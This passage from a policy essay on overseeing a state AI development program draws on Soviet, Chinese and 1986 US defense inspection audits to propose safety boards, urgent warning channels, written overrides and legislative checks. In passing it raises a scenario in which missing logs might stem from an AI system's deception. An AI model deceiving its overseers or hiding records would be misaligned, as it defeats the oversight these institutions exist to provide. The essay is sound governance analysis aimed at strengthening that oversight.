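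A separate safety body would not have promised to deliver a system by a set date. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give a board of technical experts binding authority over the project's main decisions. Reports of dangerous capabilities would go to the board, named officials in the executive branch, an internal audit team, and a team that estimates risks but does not manage them. Sending each report to all of them at once would make it harder to suppress. Harrison and Simonov describe how information about quality in Soviet industry passed up through many levels of administration, where officials at each level could conceal defects.

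In the example, such a board would probably order at least a short halt. Whether the halt lasted would depend on who appoints the board's members and who gets blamed if the system is late. Hastings-Woodhouse counts the board as part of the project's leadership, so its members might also feel responsible for the deadline. The Soviet party's auditors answered to neither the army nor industry, yet in wartime they too pressed military representatives not to hold up deliveries. Russia's separate arms purchasing agency had little to do for years because the military kept doing its own buying. A safety body needs guaranteed access and money as well as a formal place in the organization.

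A legislature is under the least pressure from the deadline, but it is also the least able to act before it. June 1 might pass before a committee could arrange a secret briefing, and few members could judge whether missing logs resulted from deception or a software fault. A legislature can still control money, change the law and question the people who overruled an inspector. It could also protect the safety body from a president who wanted to replace its members.

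How quickly warnings reach top officials depends partly on how the reporting system is designed. In 1959 the US government set up CRITIC, a system for sending urgent intelligence warnings to the president and other top officials. According to a declassified account cited by Hastings-Woodhouse, in its first year CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. She suggests a similar channel for dangerous AI capabilities. This would solve the problem of slow reports, but an official who wants the system delivered on schedule could still ignore them.

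The Soviet cases suggest using several of these readers for different purposes. The inspector could stop the work for a few days on their own authority. The safety body would then decide whether to extend the halt, and the program head could appeal to the president or prime minister. The president or prime minister could overrule the safety body only in writing, with a copy to a legislative committee within, say, three days. Nobody has tried this arrangement in an AI program, and the periods are only examples. The written record and the copy are meant to prevent what could happen under the Soviet rules, where an appeal to officials who wanted the weapons could succeed without any outsider hearing about it.

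Inspectors in this arrangement would still work inside the program, read its records and be able to stop it. But they would no longer be customer inspectors in the full Soviet sense, because the safety body would pay and promote them, and the customer would keep its own staff there to check that the system worked.

### Authoritarian rule or the arrangement itself

Someone who wants customer inspectors in a democratic country's AI program could object that the Soviet and Chinese inspectors' failures may have come from authoritarian rule and might not recur elsewhere. Factory managers under Stalin could denounce an inspector to the secret police. In China, investigators and courts answer to the same military leadership as the people who buy the weapons.

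The United States has also stationed representatives in its arms plants, and in the 1980s Congress asked for an evaluation of how well they were working. GAO's *Quality Assurance* (1986), an audit by Congress's own investigators, found that the representatives had handed some of their inspection duties to the contractors they were supposed to inspect. Army and navy representatives did not always carry out mandatory inspections. The army's information system understated how often contractors were doing the government's inspections, so officials who relied on it would have overestimated how much the government was checking.

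The representatives also could not easily use the data at their plants to spot recurring defects. The services' own reviews had found widespread quality problems among contractors, and blamed weak inspection on poor methods and a shortage of qualified people. The Soviet army had complained of such shortages in the 1930s, and the Chinese military still had them in 2011.

This is good evidence that some of the faults come from the arrangement itself. An inspector who is short of time or skill will tend to rely on the supplier's own checks under any form of government. It is weaker evidence about pressure to deliver, since the findings concern neglect and do not show that American officers accepted bad weapons because their commanders wanted them. The audit also took place in peacetime, when officers should have been less tempted to accept bad weapons.

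Democracy did make a difference afterward, because Congress could request the audit and both Congress and the public could read it. Soviet auditors found similar lapses at the time, but historians had to wait half a century or more to read their files. Publicity was not enough to fix the problem, though. GAO reported that the services had not agreed on a new approach suggested by a former assistant secretary of defense. A departmental council set up to deal with quality had produced no department-wide solution and had not followed through on an earlier attempt.

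A state AI program would probably be much more secret than an ordinary arms plant, so it would lose some of this advantage. Leicht, who writes about AI policy, warned in September 2026 that giving national security agencies too large a role would move power far from democratic oversight. He prefers independent evaluators whom the government empowers and can call on. He thinks the government does not yet have the expertise, and that developers would stop talking freely if security officials joined their internal chat channels. He admits that evaluators may grow too close to the companies, but thinks this danger is greater while companies can choose whether to let them in.

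Leicht writes about private developers, which the government can force to give evaluators access. In a state program, the government itself would be under inspection, and independent evaluators would depend on it for access and security clearances, much as Transluce now depends on OpenAI. To make them less dependent, a legislature would have to guarantee their access by law and keep some staff with the clearance and training to audit the inspectors as GAO did in 1986.
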